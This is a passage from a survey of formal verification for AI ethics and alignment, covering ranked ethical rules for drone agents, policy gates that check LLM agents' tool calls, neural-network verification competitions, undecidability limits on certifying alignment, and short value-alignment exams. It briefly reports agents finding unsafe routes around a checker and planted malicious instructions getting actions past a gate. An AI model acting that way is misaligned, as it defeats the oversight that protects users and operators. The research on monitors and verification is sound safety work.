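The same approach works for a ranking of many principles. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a programming language called Ethan for agents that control unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, the agent follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no plan left or its plan isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

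Each principle has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The agent compares the most serious violations first and moves down the ranks only to break a tie. Unlike the rescue robot, it never adds up small harms until they outweigh a large one. The researchers tried it on three emergencies, worked out with a former air force navigator and a private pilot:

| Emergency | Option | Ranks of possible violations | Agent's choice |
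|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left, into the runway lights | 1, 2 | Chosen |
| | Turn right, towards a member of staff | 1, 3 | |
| | Continue towards a manned aircraft | 4 | |
| An oncoming aircraft fails to give way | Turn left, against the rules | 2 | First |
| | Return to base | 4 | Second, after turning left fails |
| | Make an emergency landing | 2, 3, 4 | |
| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty road | 2, 4 | Chosen |
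| | Land in a field with power lines | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| | Land in a field with people | 2, 5 | |

In the oncoming-aircraft case, Dennis and colleagues let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so the checker covered every order in which plans might succeed or fail. For each of the four principles, they proved that if the agent's chosen plan violates the principle, then every plan it has not yet tried violates that principle or another on a list of those at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

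These four properties concern only whether each remaining plan has some sufficiently serious violation. An agent that wrongly preferred the emergency landing to the return to base would satisfy all four, since both options risk a collision with an aircraft. The researchers say further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the best option. A later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), describes the agent as choosing the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

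The proof also assumes the ranking is correct. In the original paper, the printed code for the runway emergency lists the ranks backwards, with damage to the agent's own aircraft as 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft as 1. An agent that used those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. The proof would still succeed if the researchers derived the properties from the same numbers. It would fail only if they wrote the properties separately, from the order they intended.

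Even a correct ranking may not cover every case. The agent assumes it is in one known context at a time, such as taxiing or landing. If two contexts overlap and each ranks a different principle second, the agent has no rule for how those two principles compare.

### When the rule itself is wrong

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish two kinds of property. The first is that a program applies its ethical theory correctly. For example, one robot used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test ranking of its priorities. A checker proved that if the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which requires it to protect itself, every alternative violated one of the first two. The second is that the system chooses the right action in a particular scenario where people agree on what that action is.

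Their example of why both are needed is a smart home that did not evacuate people during a fire. Its program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The fire happened in the dark, so people could leave only if the house turned on the lights. The developers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because the lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10.

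The total was clearly positive. But having the lights on was now a bad consequence and also the means of getting people out, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. The program had applied the theory correctly and would have passed the first kind of check, but it violated the scenario property that the house always evacuates when there is a fire.

Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that approval from the people affected is not enough. Each line of the model looked reasonable, and many people would have approved it without noticing what followed from it. The developers themselves could not agree on a fix. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, so that it is no longer a step towards the exit.

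A single scenario check can also cover many variations. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, the researchers checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed that the agent used a public road only when no empty field was available. Such a check comes closer to validation, although someone still has to think of the scenario and know the right answer.

### Perception and prediction

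These decision rules depend on accurate information. Ethan's agent relies on the planner's labels. If the planner overlooks the people in a field, the agent may land there even though the proof that it chose the least bad plan is correct.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviewed systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that, in the case studies, the systems either gathered evidence in very simple ways or were given it. One early system, which restricted autonomous weapons to lawful targets, assumed that other software could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war.

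Prediction is harder for some values than for others. A simulator can predict whether a robot will hit someone, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to a person's autonomy, or privacy risks when information passes among relatives and health workers. A proof about an agent that ranks privacy first may therefore depend on a prediction that nobody knows how to make.

### Checking language-model agents against written policies

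A language model has no list of decision rules to check, and proofs about neural networks need different methods. However, a language-model agent acts by calling tools, and rules about tool calls can be explicit. Recent systems translate a written policy into logic and check the agent's actions against it.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this before the agent acts. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours and has not flown any part of the trip. The second condition becomes a formula that requires every call cancelling a reservation to come after a call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that no flights had been flown.

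The language model writes a plan with explicit branches, and a program verifier called Dafny checks every path through it. One faulty plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, without checking for flown flights. Dafny rejects this plan before the agent has touched the reservation, and the model must repair the plan. Because the agent might still depart from a verified plan, a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would violate a formula.

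He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, including airline and retail customer service. With their system, every run conformed to the formulas, while conformance under the alternatives never exceeded 93%. The 100% score follows from the design, because the monitor blocks every call that would violate a formula.

On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 13 violations when it followed an unverified plan and 10 when it followed a verified one. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added the monitor. Verification alone raised the share of tasks completed without a violation only from 44% to 46%, while the whole system raised it to 60%.

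*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a simpler gate with no theorem prover. A language model proposes rules from the policy, and an ordinary program repairs or rejects defective ones. The gate then checks each tool call using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the user has agreed.

On airline tasks, the share of the agent's calls that changed data and violated the policy fell from 66.3% of all data-changing calls without the gate to 2.6% with it. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate encoding of the policy, so the counts can include violations of clauses that the gate's own rules missed. The rates still depend on how the policy is interpreted. Under a more permissive reading of the clause that requires users to confirm changes, the airline rate without the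 gate was 36.8%.

### Errors in translation

Checking an action against a formula is now fast and reliable, but translating the written policy into that formula is much less so. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. It also cautions that most of the field's main findings rest on one or two narrow studies.

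Yu and colleagues measured a different kind of error, rules that cannot work as written. This defect appeared in 37% of the 79 candidate rules that a language model extracted from the airline policy and in 13% of the 53 it extracted from the retail policy. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a ban on using any tool before authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

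Other mistranslations produce working rules that enforce the wrong policy. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

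People still do much of the correcting. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, and fixed further mistakes in the formulas while auditing the results. Several recent systems automate part of this work:

- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes translating each formal rule back into ordinary language without access to the original, then comparing the two versions.
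- In *MANTRA* (2026), a solver searches for sequences of actions on which two separate encodings of the same policy disagree.
- *interwhen* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to prove that checking code matches a specification. A language model wrote that specification from the policy, so the proof would not catch a misreading of the policy itself.

Back-translation and comparison can miss an error if both versions misread an ambiguous clause in the same way.

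Some policies also contain rules that the chosen language cannot express. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones, so on its own it cannot enforce a rule like the airline's, which depends on what the agent has already checked.

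The study also shows how much a low violation rate depends on which rules researchers include. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for 23 of the 88 rules and counted no violations with these in place. When Mondl and colleagues replayed the same 300 runs on ordinary tasks, their broader set of rules blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. The agents may have been violating the rest of the policy almost constantly, or the translated rules may have been too strict. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered but did not test whether agents could still do useful work under them.

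An agent whose unsafe actions are blocked may still fail to complete its task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a checker stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Stricter rules can also block legitimate work. In a test with a workplace messaging system, Yu and colleagues planted malicious instructions in content the agent would read, and 15 of 105 attacks got an action past the gate. Tightening one rule stopped all 15, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

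## Proving properties of learned systems

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment. Even if the weights are hard to interpret, a trained network is a mathematical function, so researchers can prove facts about its output for a whole range of inputs, including infinitely many that nobody has tried.

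### A network small enough to check by hand

A common adjustment is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. This holds in a few trials, where the inputs (1, 0) give 1 and (0.3, 0.7) give 0.4, but trials alone cannot cover every input.

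The quickest method of proof tracks the smallest and largest values each unit could produce. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method bounds each unit independently and so includes the impossible case where both output 1 at once.

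Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the network outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs zero and the network outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A third method uses straight lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with this line gives

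(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the specification without splitting. The lines record how each unit depends on the inputs, so x₁ and x₂ cancel out.

Larger networks usually need both techniques. A verifier computes straight-line bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it picks a unit whose input could be either positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With 300 undecided units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds often eliminate nearly all of these cases early, but they are not guaranteed to.

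### What current verifiers can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition between verifiers. Each problem consisted of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

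Three verifiers solved all 186 problems about a family of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems took days when researchers first studied them. The competition's winner also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify.

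Most of these problems concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Robustness is an engineering requirement, but the same methods can address some human values. For example, a lender might want to prove that two applicants who differ only in sex always get the same decision. That property compares two runs of one network. The competition's older specification format could not express such comparisons, but a version introduced this year can.

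One set of problems comes close to testing honesty. Its designers cite European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. A chatbot can comply only if it recognises the question however the user words it. The designers used a language model to turn each question and its reworded versions into points, each a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. A verifier then had to determine whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly. Two verifiers solved all 1,080 problems, including similar ones about medical queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

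Neither a counterexample nor a proof settles whether a chatbot is honest. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also covers only the classifier, so a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still claim to be human.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the winner, which was penalised once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change depending on which software runs the network.

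### Why transformers are harder

The competition included two vision transformers, which use the design behind today's language models to classify images. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each. The task was to prove that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range would not change the label. The winner proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, so these problems are a weak test of whether ACT's extra proofs were correct. The organisers penalised ACT ten times on other problems.

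*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to self-attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the others. Self-attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then uses a function called softmax to turn the resulting scores into proportions. When a verifier splits the problem by whether a ReLU unit's input is positive, the unit is exactly linear in each case. Products and softmax stay curved after every split, so straight-line bounds on them leave some error, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

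Verifiers can handle some transformers if few inputs vary. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators in which only five input numbers varied, each within a small range. Some of these generators contained transformers.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in the set it is checking. Proofs about language models therefore need sets of texts with a structure that the verifier can use, such as all texts that match a certain pattern.

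*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend what researchers learn about a model from a single input to a limited range of similar inputs. A value such as honesty concerns what a model does over whole conversations, a far larger range.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation of a simple specification in a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

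One set of competition problems shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test this clause:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

A network can have one unit for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, which outputs 1 if the variables' values break the clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The network can then output 1 minus the sum of these units, which reaches 1 only if the values break no clause. Two more units per variable can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the network's output never reaches 1 is the same as proving that the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

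Four verifiers nevertheless solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns how solving time grows in the worst case, so it does not mean that a particular network is hard to verify.

Some researchers have used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower bound on network verification time that assumed the hypothesis can no longer be justified by it. Katz and colleagues' result still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but not in polynomial time.

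Verification is harder still for transformers that read texts of any length. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each position attends only to the one highest-scoring position. The transformer either accepts or rejects a text, and they ask whether there is any text it accepts. If accepting a text represents doing something forbidden, a proof that the transformer accepts no text shows that it is safe in that respect.

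Deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can count extremely high. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, a number with 309 digits when N = 10. A transformer could therefore reject every text anyone will ever write and still accept one that is extremely long.

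This result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if every problem in NP has one. But it applies only when the text can be arbitrarily long, so it doesn't cover a deployed model with a fixed maximum input length. Such a model may still have too many possible inputs to check one by one.

### Programs that nobody can clear

For systems that can run any program, no general method can answer some questions, however much time it has. This matters for agents that write and run their own code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether to let it run. One rule is that a program must never open a safe.

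Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program obeys the rule against opening the safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program for a million steps without the safe opening would not prove that it never will. A gatekeeper who could correctly judge every program of this kind could also determine whether any computation ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

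Anyone who watches long enough will see every violation of this rule, so the failure is only in confirming compliance. Pérez-Acle defines confidentiality as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives. Nobody can confirm every program that keeps the secret, because two outputs that have matched so far may differ later. Nobody can confirm every leak either, because when one run publishes a further line and the other does not, the second run may have stopped or may just be slow.

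A time limit makes all these questions answerable in principle, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for nearly as long as the limit. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are mostly constructed deliberately. This offers little reassurance if the program's author might be trying to get past the checker.

However, a gatekeeper can work without judging every program. It only needs a checkable set that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. For example, it could accept only programs written in a language that has no command for opening the safe. This would exclude some harmless programs, but every program it admitted would obey the rule.

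### Can anyone certify alignment?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies results like these to alignment as a whole. Agarwal considers three properties that a certification procedure might have:

- It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it certifies every aligned system, with a certificate that covers all possible inputs.
- It is tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

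Agarwal argues that if alignment means behaving correctly over an open-ended range of inputs, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

The argument rests on two theorems. The first is that no sound and complete procedure is tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from Katz and colleagues' result if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm (P ≠ NP). For systems that can carry out any computation, alignment is undecidable, meaning no procedure always reaches the right answer. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the first part of this theorem applies to them.

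According to the second theorem, a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes inputs from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 for any input above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, so those nine tests do not distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one.

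The proof of this second theorem assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by testing it. A verifier that can read the system's weights is not limited to testing, and in Agarwal's example it could look up θ. Similarly, the proof about the network with two ReLU units covers infinitely many inputs with only two cases. The theorem therefore applies to evaluations that only observe behaviour, but not to most of the tools in the competition. If P and NP are different, the first theorem is still enough to establish the three-way conflict.

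Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden units. Interval bounds proved its safety property on areas covering up to 49% of the intended region, but were inconclusive on those covering 64% or more. Agarwal treats this as confirming the second theorem, but interval bounds also failed on the network with two units, where splitting into cases worked. The trained network was only 95% accurate, so the property may be false in part of the region. The experiment shows that interval bounds are weak, but not how much a better verifier could prove.

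Agarwal's practical advice is sounder than the second theorem. Anyone who claims that a system is safe should state which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs and specification the guarantee covers, and what it does not cover. A hospital that receives a certificate for its records agent could then check whether the guarantee covers messages in languages other than English.

### Building systems so that proofs are possible

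The hardness results rule out a single method that works quickly on every system, but a developer needs a proof about only one system and can design that system to make the proof easier.

In one set of competition problems, verifiers had to prove or refute that a small controller would keep a physical system safe starting from any state in a bounded region, not just from states near a few examples. The systems had between two and six state variables. The best verifiers solved all 12, proving six and refuting six.

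Making networks easier to verify can make them less useful, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a stronger guarantee. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained so that verifiers can prove their robustness. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the label was both correct and robust for 66.0% of all test images. For changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

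Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue for designing AI systems to be aligned rather than inspecting them for alignment. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so that alignment follows from the architecture. They also want each system to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps, which removes one source of undecidability.

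Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach secures only one fixed system at a time. A system that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. In his view, a certificate can stay valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

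This is a good argument against granting a permanent certificate in advance. It is a weaker objection to requiring a new proof before each change takes effect. Developers would then lose some safe improvements that are too hard to prove safe, and a system that changed often could spend much of its time waiting for verification.

A bigger difficulty for Melo and colleagues' proposal is finding operations that stay aligned when combined. Opening a patient's record may be acceptable, and so may sending an email, but emailing the record to the patient's employer is not. Proving each operation aligned on its own would not rule this out. Someone would also have to prove that every permitted combination respects the value, which brings back much of the original problem.

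### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving facts about an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

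Suppose a language model recommends insulin doses. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the specification would set a minimum safe level. The verifier could check each recommended dose before the patient receives it. It would not need to analyse the language model, which avoids the difficulty of proving properties of transformers.

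In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The agency planned to fund tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that use those tools to produce proofs, and trials in practical applications.

Critics focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs guarantee properties of symbols, not of the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately. Even the insulin example depends on how a particular patient's body behaves when they are ill.

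Making the world model more cautious helps only up to a point. If a model for a self-driving car allows other drivers to do anything, some collision is always possible and no proof will succeed. If it assumes that other drivers brake normally, the proof may succeed but will not cover those who don't. The model can instead assign probabilities to what other drivers do, but someone has to estimate them, and rare events such as a driver losing consciousness are the hardest to estimate.

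The approach looks most promising where the relevant science is mature. The competition included networks that predict how to run a power grid. Their specifications came from physical and operating limits, such as the requirement that the power flowing into and out of each point balance. The winner solved 68 of 69 problems about how badly the networks' predictions could break these limits. Even here, the designers acknowledge that the variations in demand they used do not exactly match physical laws.

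Social values have no equations like those that describe a power grid. A proof that an assistant protects its user's privacy would need a world model that predicts what each reader could infer from a message, which depends on what that reader already knows. It would also need a specification of unacceptable inferences, and writing one raises the same difficulties as writing down any value. For now, guaranteed safe AI is a more convincing way to keep a grid stable than to check that a system respects people's privacy.

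### What machine-written proofs change

Until recently, computer-checked proofs were impractical for most software because experts had to write them by hand. AI systems can now write them, even for research-level mathematics such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers are also applying language models to proofs about practical software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), for example, concerns proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system, whose original proofs took people years to write.

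AI can also write verification tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers never penalised it.

Vibecheck's record is a different kind of evidence from a computer-checked proof. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step, so people can accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Vibecheck reports that a property holds, but the competition did not require a proof that another program could check. Confidence in its answers therefore rests on how well it did on test problems. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs would make it much safer to rely on a verifier whose code nobody has read line by line.

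Making proofs easier to produce should help most where a proof was already possible but took too much work, such as for the ordinary software around a language model. A hospital could ask for a proof that its records agent cannot open a file without logging the access, and for a new proof after every update. This would guarantee that auditors can see each access, though they would still have to judge whether it was necessary.

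AI can find short proofs that people have missed, but some proofs will remain impractical however skilled the AI that writes them. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, some ReLU networks satisfy their specifications but have no short proof of this in any proof system.

A flawless proof does not correct a mistake in the specification. Lean could be used to confirm that a program blocks every message containing a listed identifier, even though other details in a message can still identify a patient. This risk may grow as proofs become easier to produce, because developers may come to prefer specifications that are easy to prove, and these often require the least of the system.

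When proofs take little effort to produce, it is easier to look for such mistakes. A specifier can write a program that plainly violates the value and ask the AI to prove that the program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. The specifier can also ask for proofs of consequences that everyone expects, such as that the house in Dennis and Fisher's example always evacuates people during a fire. World models have to be tested by comparing their predictions with measurements, because a proof assumes the model is accurate.

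## Testing an agent's values with a few chosen questions

Brown and colleagues compare their exam to a driving test. A tester turns one person's values into a short list of questions, then gives the same list to any robot. The exam requires only the robot's answers, while proving facts about a learned system usually requires access to its inner workings.

### Alignment as a limit on loss

Brown and colleagues represent the person's values by a reward function. The value of a policy in state s is the total reward it can expect from there on. Later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. If V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from s, and V′(s) is what the robot's policy achieves, then the robot is aligned within ε if

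V\*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

This means that whatever state the robot starts in, the value its choices give the person is at most ε below the best achievable. If ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned. The standard covers every state, including rare ones, so a care robot that would abandon its patient in a fire is misaligned even if it behaves perfectly all year and no fire breaks out.

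### From values to a matrix

The exam assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses an island. The person's weights, w, are 50 for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water.

The tester works out the person's best policy. In every state, the tester then compares each best action, a, with each worse action, b. Let Φ(a) be the discounted amounts of goal, land and water that the robot can expect to meet if it takes a and then follows the best policy. Φ(b) is the same for b. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a is better than b by exactly

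w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b))

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

Each difference Φ(a) − Φ(b) becomes one row of a matrix, Δ. The person's own weights give a positive number on every row, because a is always better than b. The robot, with weights w′, passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive.

The proof that this works assumes the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action with the highest value by its own reward function. If the robot passes, it cannot gain by departing from the person's best policy at any single step, so that policy is also best by the robot's weights. Every action the person would reject is strictly worse by those weights, so the robot never takes one.

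The entries have to be above zero because a robot whose weights were all zero would score zero on every row. It would be indifferent between all actions and might take any of them.

An aligned robot can still fail the exam. Suppose the person is equally happy with two routes home and dislikes a third. A robot that ranks the first route highest, the third next and the second last will always take the first, which suits the person. It fails the exam because it ranks the third route above the second.

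### The island, worked through

Take two simplified rows that ignore discounting, with the features in the order goal, land, water. In the row (1, −2, 0), the better action leads to one more goal square and two fewer land squares. In the row (0, 1, −1), it leads to one more land square and one fewer water square.

| Robot's weights | Row (1, −2, 0) | Row (0, 1, −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, −1, −50) | 52 | 49 | Pass |
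| (5, −1, −2) | 7 | 1 | Pass |
| (50, −5, −1) | 60 | −4 | Fail |

The first robot has the same weights as the person. The second has very different weights but makes the same choices here. The third gives land a lower weight than water, so it would swim where the person wants it to walk.

Each row splits the set of all possible weights in two. The weights that pass every row form a region with flat sides, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. Many rows are unnecessary. For example, (1, −1, −1) is the sum of the two rows above, so any robot that passes both would pass it too. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds such rows, and dropping them keeps the exam short.

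A pass applies only to the environment the tester used. On another island, walking around a square of water might take three extra squares of land, which gives the row (0, 3, −1). The person's weights give this row a score of 47, so the person wants the robot to walk around the water. The second robot's weights give it a score of −1, so that robot would go through the water.

### What the tester can ask

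Many robots cannot report their weights, so Brown and colleagues consider several kinds of question. The table gives the largest number of questions needed on the island, where there are three features and each move has only one possible result.

| Question to the robot | How the tester uses the answer | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| What are your weights? | Multiplies Δ by them | 1 |
| What is your reward in this state? | Solves equations for the weights | 3 |
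| How much future reward do you expect from this state or action? | Works out the rewards, then the weights | 6 |
| Which of these two journeys do you prefer? | Compares the answer with the person's preference | 2 |
| What would you do in this state? | Checks whether the person would approve | No number is enough |

In general, a tester needs at most one reward question per feature. Value questions take longer because the reward in a state equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state, so the tester has to ask about every state that could follow.

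Preference questions suit a robot that can choose between options but cannot describe its own reward function. The two questions for the island check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and prefers crossing land to crossing water.

Questions about actions require the least from the robot and provide the weakest guarantee. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the robot might act at random. A robot that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some state would still have about a 37% chance of giving 100 right answers in a row there. A tester who could see the probability of each action could determine whether the robot is exactly aligned in a finite world, but only by checking every state.

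Since a tester can rarely check every state, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which ones to ask about:

- The critical-states method picks states where the best action beats the average action by more than a set threshold.
- The teaching method finds the journeys that would best teach the person's values to a learner, then asks the robot what it would do at each step.
- The matrix method removes unnecessary rows from Δ and asks about the states that the remaining rows came from.

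On the island, the matrix method needed only two states. The teaching method used a journey that started near the water and had some repetition, and the critical-states method produced many redundant questions. An aligned robot always passes all three tests, but a misaligned robot can also pass any of them.

### Results in grid worlds and simulated driving

Brown and colleagues gave the exams to misaligned robots with randomly chosen weights in random grid worlds. Questions about weights and preferences caught every one. Among the methods that use questions about actions, the teaching method was nearly perfect. The matrix method used fewer questions but missed more misaligned robots. The critical-states exam grew longer as the grid grew, even when the values being tested were no more complicated.

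The perfect scores were to be expected because these robots were rational and used the person's features, as the theorem requires. The accuracy figures also count only misaligned robots, so an exam that failed every robot would have scored 100%. The figures therefore don't measure how often the exam fails aligned robots.

In a driving simulator, the researchers no longer assumed that the person could write down their weights. A program showed a simulated person pairs of car journeys, recorded which journey they preferred in each pair and estimated the weights from the answers. It then turned the same questions into an exam by removing duplicates, redundant questions and pairs in which the two journeys' values differed by less than ε, because a driver aligned within ε could reasonably choose either.

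The best of these exams classified every driver correctly, and one did so with only six questions, selected from 100. Collecting more than 50 answers from the simulated person helped little. However, the researchers determined which drivers were really aligned by checking whether each driver agreed with the simulated person on a set of more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. The result therefore shows that a short exam can replace a long one, but not how well either exam predicts driving.

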